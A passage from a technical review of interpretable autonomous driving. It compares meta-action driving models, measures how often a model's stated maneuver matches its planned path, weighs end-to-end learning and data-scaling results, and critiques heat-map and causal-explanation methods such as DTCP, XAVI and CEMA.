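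On the NAVSIM benchmark, the larger DriveMA scored 91.2 and RAP scored 93.8. NAVSIM's simulation is non-reactive (other vehicles do not respond to what the planner does), although Zheng and colleagues call it closed-loop.

The ranking is less informative than how the score changed as Zheng and colleagues added each part of the method. The last column is the share of cases in which the path passed the check against the label.

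| Training of the 2B model | Overall score | Hardest subset | Label and path agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only, no meta-action | 7.741 | 7.094 | – |
| Meta-action, then path | 7.804 | 6.832 | 90.6% |
| The same, with pretraining on driving decisions | 7.893 | 7.189 | 91.3% |
| Plus standard GRPO with all rewards | 7.978 | 7.087 | 96.0% |
| Plus separate rewards, path quality only | 8.009 | 7.146 | 88.5% |
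| Plus separate rewards, path quality and label | 8.038 | 7.018 | 91.3% |
| Plus separate rewards, path quality and consistency | 8.052 | 7.029 | 98.8% |
| Plus separate rewards, all three | 8.060 | 7.251 | 98.8% |

Adding the meta-action raised the overall score by 0.063, about a fifth of the total gain of 0.319, but lowered the score on the hardest subset. Most of the gain came from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues do not report reinforcement learning for the model without meta-actions, so it is unclear how much of the later gain depends on having them. The reinforcement learning also used the benchmark's own score as the reward for path quality, which would probably have helped a model without meta-actions too.

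When the researchers rewarded only path quality, the driving improved, but agreement between the stated maneuver and the path fell from 91.3% to 88.5%. Agreement rose well above 90% only when they rewarded it.

Zheng and colleagues also describe DriveMA in another paper, subtitled *Rethinking Language Interfaces in Driving VLAs with One-Step Meta-Actions*. The two papers appear to be versions of one work, since they share the same authors, method name and benchmark scores. The "one-step" paper, probably the earlier version, says the code will be released, while the other links to it. The one-step paper also describes a check that compares exact labels rather than merged ones, but it reports the same agreement rates as the other paper, so the merged labels probably produced the figures in both.

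The "one-step" version includes a comparison with free-text reasoning. The table shows the distance in meters between the predicted and real positions after 5 seconds.

| Parameters | No text | Open-ended reasoning | Structured reasoning | Meta-action | Correct meta-action supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.02 | 3.93 | 3.88 | 3.62 | 2.47 |
| 4 billion | 3.64 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.38 |
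| 9 billion | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.49 | 2.38 |

The short label gave better accuracy than both kinds of reasoning and was faster to generate, but the accuracy advantage almost disappeared in the largest model. The label may mainly help small models, which are poor at writing and using long explanations.

Zheng and colleagues also tried splitting the 5 seconds into shorter intervals, each with its own speed label. More detailed labels helped when the researchers supplied the correct ones, but the network could not predict them reliably. The training data contained 4 different label sequences with a single interval and 221 with one label per second. DriveMA therefore uses one label for the whole 5 seconds and cannot output a sequence such as "slow down, then turn".

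### Counterfactual VLA: revising the label before driving

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, keep the timing that DriveMA gives up. Their model, from a team led by NVIDIA, plans 6.4 seconds ahead and outputs three parallel sequences of meta-actions, each with its own time intervals:

- speed: accelerate, decelerate, keep speed, wait, reverse
- direction: straight, left turn, right turn
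- lane: keep lane, change left, change right

A plan can thus contain "keep speed" for the first 2 seconds and "decelerate" for the rest, while the lane sequence stays at "keep lane". As in DriveMA, the training labels come from applying rules to recorded human driving, here ten times per second of recording.

The model first generates a set of meta-actions. It then generates either "Action:" followed by the path, or "Thinking:" followed by a critique of the plan, revised meta-actions and the path. In one example, the first plan would have kept the car moving toward a pedestrian who was crossing. The critique mentions the pedestrian, and the revised plan is to slow down and wait.

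Peng and colleagues find training examples for this by running an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own meta-actions and once with the correct ones. If the model's own meta-actions lead to a path that is off by more than half a meter, and the correct meta-actions lead to a better one, a bad choice of maneuver probably caused the error. For these scenes, a larger model writes a short explanation of what was wrong with the plan. During training, the researchers exclude the faulty first plan from the learning objective so the model doesn't learn to repeat it.

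The test recordings come from a private dataset of human driving in 25 countries. The model generates six possible paths per scene. The table gives the average distance in meters from the human driver's path, for the best of the six and for all six. None of these versions of the model receives the planned route.

| Version | Best of six | All six | Paths that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 | 1.828 | 2.44% |
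| Meta-actions, then path | 0.841 | 1.622 | 2.24% |
| With critiques, first round of training | 0.765 | 1.561 | 1.91% |
| With critiques, second round of training | 0.765 | 1.503 | 1.94% |

Meta-actions alone reduced the best-of-six error by 9%, a clearer benefit than in DriveMA. Adding critiques and extra training on difficult scenes reduced it by another 9%, from 0.841 to 0.765. About two-thirds of this second reduction came from the extra training, since the error fell to 0.791 when Peng and colleagues trained on the same scenes without the critiques.

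The critiques also made the average path worse, even though they improved the best one. Preventing the first-round model from writing critiques raised its best-of-six error from 0.765 to 0.790 but lowered its average error over all six paths from 1.561 to 1.489. A car drives only one path, so the average matters at least as much. Forcing the model to write a critique every time raised its best-of-six error to 0.932, because the revisions often replaced good meta-actions with bad ones. Without either constraint, the first-round model wrote critiques in 15% of scenes, mostly difficult ones, and the second-round model did so in 8%.

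### Other label sets

The survey describes two more systems from 2025. AlphaDrive uses GRPO to improve its meta-actions, with rewards for path quality, correct decisions and correct format. DriveAgent-R1 learns first from written reasoning and then from rewards for its path and meta-actions.

*WorkDrive* (2026), a system for roadworks, generates an explanation, a lateral meta-action chosen from five options, and a path of 15 waypoints. Adding the meta-action to a version that already generated explanations reduced the average path error by about 7%. The reward multiplies a score for correct format by a score for consistency, which is checked by comparing the meta-action with the path's average curvature. An output with the wrong format therefore gets no reward, even if its path matches its meta-action.

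NVIDIA's Alpamayo models state a maneuver and its cause in a sentence instead of using a fixed label, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". A sentence can include more detail than a label, but it is harder to check by rule. A separate component then generates the path from the images and the sentence. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward that combines the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action, and the quality of the path.

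| System | What it announces | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| DriveMA | One of 4 speed labels and one of 10 direction labels | 5 s |
| Counterfactual VLA | Timed sequences from 5 speed, 3 direction and 3 lane labels | 6.4 s |
| WorkDrive | An explanation and one of 5 direction labels | 15 waypoints |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A free sentence with a maneuver and a reason | 6.4 s |

Their driving results are not comparable, because the researchers used different data and measures.

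### How often the path matches the announcement

Researchers call the mismatch between a model's stated maneuver and its path the language-action gap. Two recent studies measured it in models built by others. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took cases where the stated maneuver was a movement to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged by hand whether paths from Alpamayo 1.5 carried out the stated maneuver.

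| Model | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DriveMA, before reinforcement learning | Label and path, by rule | 90.6–91.3% |
| DriveMA, fully trained | Label and path, by rule | 98.8% |
| WorkDrive, with meta-actions | Direction label and curvature | 80.2% |
| AutoVLA, on two datasets | Stated side and side where the path ends | 187 of 202 (93%) and 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Stated side and side where the path ends | 59 of 121 (49%) |
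| Alpamayo 1.5 | Stated side and side where the path ends | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Stated maneuver and path, judged by people | 74 of 100 (74%) |

The two figures for Alpamayo 1.5 differ so much partly because of road bends. Manalu and colleagues measure left and right from the direction the car initially faces. In Yu and colleagues' trash-bin example, the road bends right, so the car ends up 6.6 meters to the right of its initial heading. Relative to its lane, however, it moved from 0.96 meters right of the center to 0.54 meters left, as announced. Manalu and colleagues' measure would count this as a contradiction, so 46% is probably too low.

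The 74%, on the other hand, may be too high for steering maneuvers, because it also covers simpler statements such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle". It also leaves out 50 of the 150 statements, which Yu and colleagues first excluded as unreliable, mostly for getting something in the scene wrong. Only 16 of 42 statements about lane changes were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping the lane. The statements are therefore least reliable for lane changes, when a passenger would most want to know what the car is about to do.

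A mismatch between the statement and the path can warn that the path is unsafe. Among the 100 reliable statements, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching paths. Yu and colleagues also built monitors to detect mismatches automatically. The best one gives a language model the path's position relative to the lane, and it found 21 of the 26 mismatches with 4 false alarms. Without the lane information, the same language model found 18 with 15 false alarms.

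### Does the label cause the path?

A high rate of agreement between the label and the path does not show that the label influenced the path, because both may depend on the same input. If the camera shows a red light, the network may output the label "stop" and a path that stops, both because of the light. The two would agree even if the network ignored the label when it generated the path. Agreement can also be high by chance. If 80% of labels and 80% of paths were "forward", and the network chose them independently, they would still match in at least 64% of scenes.

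To test whether the label affects the path, researchers have to change the label while keeping the images the same. Manalu and colleagues edited the models' stated reasoning in several ways, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the effect of rewording alone. The table gives the results as a share of how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

| Model | Stated side matches path | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted |
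|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (first dataset) | 93% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 49% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 46% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated decision but hardly changed when the researchers negated that decision. Removing the text altogether affected the path more than changing the text's meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 had the lowest agreement between decision and path but responded most consistently to a changed decision. Ranking these models by agreement would therefore put them in the wrong order for judging whether the stated decision affects the driving.

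False text changed the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned, but deleting the text had almost no effect, presumably because the images already contain most of what a correct sentence would add.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak in all the models they tested, but blanking out the cameras is a severe comparison. Changing the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path about 2.1 meters more than merely rewording it did, roughly the size of a nudge around an obstacle. Yu and colleagues' *VLADriveBench* (2026) also found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions, while that of another model, ORION, does not. Those tests ran in a simulator whose images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text than it would on real roads.

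Other evidence suggests that written reasoning often contributes little to planning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the reasoning from training hardly changed the models' planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them considerably. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the car and why. The models that answered best did not produce more accurate paths.

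There is better evidence that short meta-actions affect the planned path. When Peng and colleagues replaced their model's own meta-actions with the correct ones, its best-of-six error fell from 0.841 to 0.483 meters. In DriveMA's smallest version, the same change reduced the error after 5 seconds by about a third. The images stayed the same, so the new labels must have changed the paths. However, the correct labels came from the drives the models were trying to predict, and they usually fit what the cameras showed. A harder test would supply a wrong label, such as "accelerate" at a red light. If the car stopped anyway, it would be safer, but the label would be a less faithful explanation of what it did.

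## Learned drivers without maneuvers, explained afterwards

If the maneuver a network outputs often has little effect on the path, a developer may ask why the network should output one. Tesla and Wayve train networks that go from sensor data to driving without a hand-written list of maneuvers. Engineers have to use separate tools afterwards to find out why such a car braked.

### The case against hand-written categories

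Mirzaie and Rosenhahn argue in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) that hand-written rules can make cars overcautious, that each new driving scenario may need its own adjusted rules, and that such systems are expensive to build and maintain. In an NVIDIA study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues object that separate modules lose information when they pass results to each other and that their errors compound. For example, if perception describes a pedestrian only by position and speed, the planner can't account for the pedestrian looking at a phone. A network trained as a whole can pass on such details when they help it drive.

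Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave the company's reasons in a post on October 25, 2025, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). *Introduction: A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes him as writing that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. He also called the interface between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports one of his examples, deciding whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. IGP2 could make that decision only if someone wrote a maneuver for entering an oncoming lane and decided how bad it is to drive through a puddle.

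Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, also has a commercial reason to build one general model. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. He wants to spread the cost over "one large intelligence" that adapts quickly to each customer's needs.

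Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends fewer, larger models, so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determines what is relevant. But the company rejects a single black box. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts train together end to end and exchange learned numerical representations. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road map, which other software can check. Waymo and Tesla therefore both favor end-to-end training but disagree about how much of the resulting model must be open to inspection. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot retry after a mistake.

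The argument that maneuvers lose information is stronger than the argument that they make a car too cautious. A short list of maneuvers can't cover every situation, such as a puddle or a badly parked van. But in IGP2's tests, a strict "give way" rule and poor predictions caused much of the waiting at junctions, and IGP2 drove more assertively with almost the same maneuvers.

### How performance grows with data and model size

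Developers of learned drivers expect them to improve with more data and computation, without new rules. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the largest test of this described in this report, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters on about 500,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received 5 seconds of traffic history and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once.

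The prediction error followed a power law, which means that multiplying the computation by a fixed factor divides the error by a fixed factor. The best use of ten times the computation was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The curve flattened slightly at the end. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether they were approaching the limit of what anyone can predict or whether something else was the cause, such as their limited data or information lost between perception and the model.

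They then adapted the models to plan for the ego vehicle and ran them in a closed-loop test, in which the planner's choices change what happens next. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. This measure rewards imitation as well as safety, since a car that safely went much faster than the human would fail. Failures also fell roughly along a power law as training computation grew.

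These models received a list of detected objects, the road layout and the traffic lights, but no camera images. The study therefore supports learned planning without maneuvers, but it doesn't test driving directly from sensors.

Naumann and colleagues tested driving from camera images, with 16 to 8,192 hours of training data. Their network predicts where the car should be over the next 3 seconds. The table shows the average error in meters at the end of that period. The last column shows how much data a larger network (31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million) needed to match the smaller network trained on 8,192 hours.

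| Driving | Share of data | Error, 4,096 h | Error, 8,192 h | Data the larger network needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.936 | 0.912 | about 3,000 h |
| Keeping the lane | 91.8% | 0.903 | 0.880 | 2,970 h |
| Changing lanes | 3.0% | 1.583 | 1.543 | 1,815 h |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 | 1.731 | 2,597 h |

Doubling the data reduced the overall error by only 2.6%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that the smaller network would need another 4,000 hours of data for a further 1% improvement, 29,000 hours for 3% and 273,000 hours for 5%. Their fitted curve levels off about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, which suggests that more data alone could not improve this network beyond that. These estimates may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for the result that actually took 8,192. Enlarging the network helped much more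 than collecting more data for the small one.

In closed-loop simulation on two highway routes with little traffic, the average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area stopped improving early, at around 1 kilometer after 256 hours of training data. Larger planning components did not help, nor did altering the training images to reduce the difference between real and simulated scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found that adding data does not improve closed-loop driving indefinitely.

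One likely reason is that small errors accumulate. A network that imitates human drivers is trained on few recordings of a car drifting toward the shoulder, so it has few examples to follow when it drifts there itself. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding examples of recovery or training in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute their better result partly to comparing models that differed only in scale, while many earlier studies compared different designs. But their planner also received clean object data, whereas NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated images with a network trained on real ones. Together, the two studies suggest that scale improves planning, but that better prediction scores don't guarantee better driving.

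According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), an earlier study found that adding rare scenarios to the data helped more than sampling scenarios at random.

NVIDIA's network also still uses maneuvers, which it receives as commands such as "lane change left" or "turn", with the distance to the maneuver and, for turns, the angle. In the training data, these commands come from what the human driver did next. The network learns how to carry out a lane change, but the study doesn't test whether it can determine when to make one.

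### What replaces built-in readability

A 2024 review by Kuznietsov and colleagues lists eighteen papers on end-to-end driving systems that provide extra information alongside the driving output, and two that fit a separate model to explain the learned driver.

Heat maps are the most common form of extra information. They color the parts of a camera image that seem to affect the network's output most. Some methods compute them from values inside the network, such as attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. Others cover part of the image and measure how much the steering changes. This gives more direct evidence of cause and effect, although a gray patch on the road may change the steering only because the training images contained no such patches.

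A network can also output a map of the scene from above, with lanes, vehicles and predicted movements. The map shows an engineer whether the network detected a motorcycle, but it explains the car's decision only if the planner uses it. A planner by Sadat and colleagues, which the review covers, uses the predicted map of occupied space to calculate the cost of each candidate trajectory, so an error in the map can change the car's path. If the map is only a second output, the network may mark the motorcycle correctly on it and still ignore the motorcycle in planning.

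Text reasons are easier for passengers to read. Kim and colleagues collected driving videos with written descriptions and reasons, then trained a second network to generate such text for an end-to-end driver. They aligned the attention maps of the two networks so that the text would describe the parts of the scene the driving network attends to. But two networks can attend to the same traffic light and use it differently. The experiments on Alpamayo and AutoVLA described earlier show that even a single network can generate a reason that barely affects its path.

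A surrogate is a simpler model that an engineer fits to the network's inputs and outputs. A decision tree that agrees with the network 95% of the time summarizes the network's usual behavior well, but the other 5% may include the crash under investigation. Many surrogate methods also use SHAP, which divides credit for a decision among the input features. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that SHAP's results can be inconsistent with those of other methods.

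### Training a network to spread its attention

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn try to train the network itself to be easier to interpret. They start from TCP, an existing end-to-end driver that uses one front camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. One branch predicts a path, and the other predicts throttle, brake and steering directly. TCP combines the two, giving the direct controls more weight in turns. It learns by imitating Roach, an expert driver trained with reinforcement learning.

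Inside TCP, an image passes through many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid that shows where in the image a certain learned pattern is present. Several maps may respond to the same place, which wastes capacity and makes the heat map vague. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn therefore add a diversity term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

*L*(div) = − Σ maxₗ *s*ₗ(*i*, *j*)

Here *s*ₗ(*i*, *j*) is the share of map *l*'s activity at grid position (*i*, *j*), scaled down if the map is weak overall. The formula takes the highest value among all the maps at each position and sums these values over the grid. Because of the minus sign, training increases this sum.

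Suppose two equally strong maps have four positions each. If both concentrate on the same position, the sum is 1. If both spread evenly over all four, the sum is 4 × 0.25, which is also 1. If each concentrates on a different position, the sum is 2. The term thus rewards maps that are both focused and different from each other. It contains nothing about pedestrians or traffic lights, so the network still has to learn from the driving examples which places matter.

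Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tested the new version, DTCP, in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on validation routes in two towns and on the 100 secret routes of CARLA's public leaderboard. The driving score combines route completion with an infraction multiplier, which is 1 for a drive without infractions. The lower rows show events per kilometer.

| Measure | TCP, validation | DTCP, validation | TCP, leaderboard | DTCP, leaderboard |
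|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.10 | 61.87 | 58.56 | 70.74 |
| Route completion | 88.39% | 98.35% | 83.14% | 95.60% |
| Infraction multiplier | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Red lights run | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stop signs run | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
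| Car stuck | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

DTCP drove better overall than TCP on both sets of routes. It hit fewer fixed objects, ran fewer red lights and got stuck much less often, but on the leaderboard it hit other vehicles and left the road slightly more often. It ranked fourth of 31 entries there, and the three entries above it had better infraction multipliers, between 0.84 and 0.89.

The validation result depends heavily on the weight of the diversity term. The best of six weights gave a driving score of 60.42 in this comparison, but a weight ten times larger gave 44.01, and four of the six scored below ordinary TCP. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared the weights on the same validation routes, so the leaderboard result is better evidence. But the 12-point gain on the leaderboard isn't much larger than the difference between two teams' attempts to reproduce TCP, which scored 48 and 58.

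Stop signs show the limits of the method. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn explain that the validation routes mostly have "STOP" painted on the road, which the camera sees only briefly. TCP drove more slowly and so met the simulator's stopping condition more often by accident. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn propose adding a detector for the painted sign and making the controller brake as soon as the car enters the marked area. This would probably work, but end-to-end driving was supposed to make such hand-written rules for named situations unnecessary.

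### Can the heat map be trusted?

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability goes together with fewer infractions. To measure interpretability, they compare heat maps with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. On average, TCP's highlighted area covered 6–9% of the area in these boxes, depending on the town, while DTCP's covered 27–33%.

But the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the boxes stayed at about 1–2% for both. A heat map that covers several times as much of the relevant objects without becoming more selective probably highlights an area several times larger. DTCP's heat maps also overlap far more with the road surface. Looking at the road is sensible for a driver, but a larger highlighted area would cover more pedestrians even if the network gave them no special weight.

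A second test measures the correlation between the heat map's total activity and the steering. For the control branch's steering, the correlation was −0.223 for TCP and 0.122 for DTCP. Squaring these shows that DTCP's heat maps explain less of the variation in steering than TCP's, about 1.5% compared with 5%. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, however, say that DTCP's heat maps explain more, and they interpret the change of sign as an improvement. For the path branch's steering, DTCP's figure is higher but still only about 3.5%.

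The heat maps come from EigenCam, which finds the dominant pattern in the network's image features without using the steering or braking output. If a pedestrian is prominent in those features, the heat map will highlight the pedestrian even when the car is braking for the vehicle in front. To find out which one caused the braking, an engineer would have to remove each in turn from the scene and run the network again.

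Kuznietsov and colleagues make the same objection to attention maps in general. They point out that researchers can often change attention weights without changing the output, so a high weight doesn't show that a part of the image caused the decision. A heat map centered on a pedestrian looks like the explanation a careful human driver would give, which may lead people to trust the car more than they should. DTCP's driving may well have improved, but the evidence doesn't show that clearer reasons produced the improvement, because the same change in training altered both the heat maps and the driving.

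### Does a tested driver need a readable core?

Supporters of learned driving can reply that people rarely know exactly why a human driver braked, and that a car should be judged by how often it crashes. On this view, developers should test the learned driver thoroughly and check its output, whether or not anyone can interpret how it computes that output.

Waymo's system comes close to this in practice. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. Another model, the Critic, searches driving records for mistakes, and engineers test corrections in simulation before release. In December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have.

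This is a strong reply to the claim that a car must have a readable planner to be safe. It is a weaker defense of using an unreadable network on its own, because the whole system, including its maps, lidar and validation layer, produced the safety record. Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems risk failures that are hard to understand. The company also retrains its models continually, so its 200 million miles come from many versions, and the newest has driven only some of them.

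Testing also doesn't explain individual decisions. A regulator can use a low crash rate to judge how much risk the car poses, but an investigator can't use it to learn why the car hit a particular cyclist. The validation layer can identify a trajectory that breaks a traffic law, but a lawful trajectory can still be a strange choice. And since Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, its decisions may need explaining too.

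### Is any end-to-end driver interpretable by design?

The review found that no end-to-end system was interpretable by design, and this also holds for DTCP. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn say their approach enhances interpretability directly in the model's design, but an engineer still needs EigenCam's heat map to interpret the model, and the map doesn't show how a highlighted region becomes a steering angle. Engineers can check some of the Waymo model's intermediate results, such as objects and road maps, but a learned decoder still turns these, along with unreadable representations, into a trajectory. When a model states a meta-action, the label also doesn't show how the network chose it.

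The review doesn't always apply its definition strictly, though. The class it defines includes several neural networks for perception whose internal features correspond to recognizable concepts, and even a sun-glare detector that uses heat maps. By that looser standard, DTCP might qualify.

Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller*, building a learned driver around a small set of discrete states. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every state, for example 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and features of the scene determine how these probabilities change. The states set how aggressively the car follows a moving target along its lane. An engineer can see which state is active and which parts of the scene it responds to. In one example, the network attends mainly to the road's edges as the car enters a roundabout, shifts part of its attention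 to vehicles that cut in front, and returns to the edges as the car leaves.

These states resemble maneuvers that nobody has named. The designers choose how many there are, and training determines what each one does and when the car switches between them. An engineer must therefore work out what a state means by watching the car drive, with help from saliency maps that have the same weakness as other heat maps. The input is an overhead image with lanes and vehicles already colored by type, so the system learns to plan and control but not to perceive. The system shows that training can produce a readable structure of discrete states, but the review's finding still holds for drivers that start from raw sensor data, at least under the stricter definition.

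## Whether explanations in maneuvers are true and help people

A maneuver planner's explanations refer to the same maneuvers it uses to compute its decisions, so they should be harder to get wrong than a heat map or a label that may not affect the path. But an explanation must be both faithful, meaning that it identifies what produced the decision, and helpful, meaning that it improves the listener's understanding of the car. "Changing left had a value of 0.52 and continuing had 0.31" may be faithful but useless to a passenger. The passenger may be satisfied with "The car changed lanes to keep you safe" even if the planner changed lanes to save two seconds.

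### What an account in maneuvers covers

An account in maneuvers can answer some questions about IGP2's driving and not others:

| Question | What determines the answer | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car change lanes instead of staying behind? | The values of the options in the search tree | Yes |
| Why did it expect the other car to exit? | The goal probabilities | Yes |
| Why were two seconds worth a lane change? | The weights in the reward | Only through the values they produce |
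| Why did it start braking so early before the turn? | Velocity smoothing | No |
| Why did it wobble in its lane? | The steering and speed controllers | No |
| Why did it pull out in front of the motorcycle? | Possibly perception, which is outside IGP2 | No |

An engineer can still trace the effects of smoothing and control because both follow published formulas. The reward weights are also easy to look up, but nothing in the planner explains them beyond the fact that an engineer chose them.

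Perception errors can make a faithful explanation false. Suppose a faulty detector mistakes a car's drift within its lane for a lane change, and IGP2 infers that the car is about to exit. The explanation "We pulled out because the other car was leaving" would match the planner's reasoning but be wrong about what the other car was doing. An investigator would need both the search tree and a record of what the sensors detected. The IGP2 experiments avoid this problem by using a simulated maneuver detector.

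Albrecht and colleagues wrote IGP2's explanations themselves, in a figure caption. A passenger would need a program that does the same job.

### From a finished search to a sentence

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program called XAVI, which turns a finished IGP2 search into a Bayesian network, a model of how each of many uncertain quantities depends on a few others. In this network, the other cars' goals determine their trajectories, and the trajectories affect which macro actions the search picks. The macro actions determine driving time, jerk and the other parts of the reward, which show whether a simulation ended at the goal, in a collision or in some other way.

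XAVI calculates the probabilities of macro actions by counting simulations. If 18 of the search's 30 simulations began with "change left", that action gets a probability of 0.6. This number describes how the search divided its simulations, not how likely the car is to choose that action, because the car takes the option with the highest value.

When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight, XAVI sets the first macro action in the network to "continue". It computes the most likely outcome of that plan, then compares the expected driving time, jerk and other measures with those of the actual plan. Its explanation gives the largest difference as the effect.

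To find a cause, XAVI compares the ego vehicle's plans overall with its plans when another vehicle behaves in a particular way, *b*:

*D*(*b*) = Σ *p*(ω) log₂ [*p*(ω) / *p*(ω | *b*)]

Here ω is a plan for the ego vehicle, and the sum is over all plans. A small *D* means that the distribution of plans given *b* is close to the overall distribution. In an invented example, the other car has an 80% chance of exiting and a 20% chance of going straight. The search picks "change left" 80% of the time if the other car exits and 30% of the time if it goes straight, or 70% overall. *D* is then about 0.04 for exiting and 0.49 for going straight, so XAVI gives the exit as the cause. If *D* were the same for both, XAVI would leave the other car out of the explanation.

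Grammar rules then assemble the sentence. For the lane change in IGP2's first test scenario, XAVI's answer is that going straight would likely have taken longer, because vehicle 1 "probably changes right then exits right". "Likely" and "probably" express probabilities from the network, so the passenger learns that the planner was not certain.

An explanation can be wrong even when every part of it comes from the search. In the second scenario, the ego vehicle must turn right at a junction to reach its goal. XAVI's explanation is that if the vehicle had turned left, it would have "not reached the goal because vehicle 1 likely turns left". But a left turn would have missed the goal whatever vehicle 1 did. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that vehicle 1 is not directly responsible for this outcome. XAVI selects the effect and the cause separately, and its grammar then joins them with "because".

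The measure *D* also fails when IGP2 predicts only one behavior for another vehicle, because *D* is then always zero and cannot show whether that vehicle affected the plan. A better test would be to remove the vehicle, run the search again and check whether the plan changes. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest this test but think it would take a lot of computation. They also say they cannot claim the explanations are fully faithful without a formal proof, since XAVI does not represent how the search updates its values. They tested XAVI in two scenarios with ten random starts each and did not run a user study.

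### One lane change, explained by CEMA

CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) is a later program that relies on simulation instead of a network built from the search. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a psychological theory that people select causes by imagining alternative versions of what happened and picking the factors that most consistently accompany the outcome.

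In the first scenario, vehicle 1 moves from the left lane into the right lane, just in front of the ego vehicle, and slows down to turn right at the junction ahead. A display shows that the ego vehicle is about to change to the left lane, and the passenger asks why. CEMA first looks for a purpose. It goes back to the moment before the lane change and simulates 100 possible futures, some with the lane change and some without. It then compares the average results (the numbers are invented):

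| Average result | 60 futures with the lane change | 40 futures without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to goal, in seconds | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
| Sideways acceleration, in m/s² | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Collisions per future | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The largest difference is in time, so CEMA answers, "It will decrease the time to goal."

If the passenger asks why that is faster, CEMA looks for a cause in the behavior of other vehicles. It goes further back, to the start of the ego vehicle's action before the lane change, and simulates another 100 futures. It splits each future where the lane change begins and describes both parts with yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates", "vehicle 1 is slower than the ego vehicle" and "vehicle 1 turns right".

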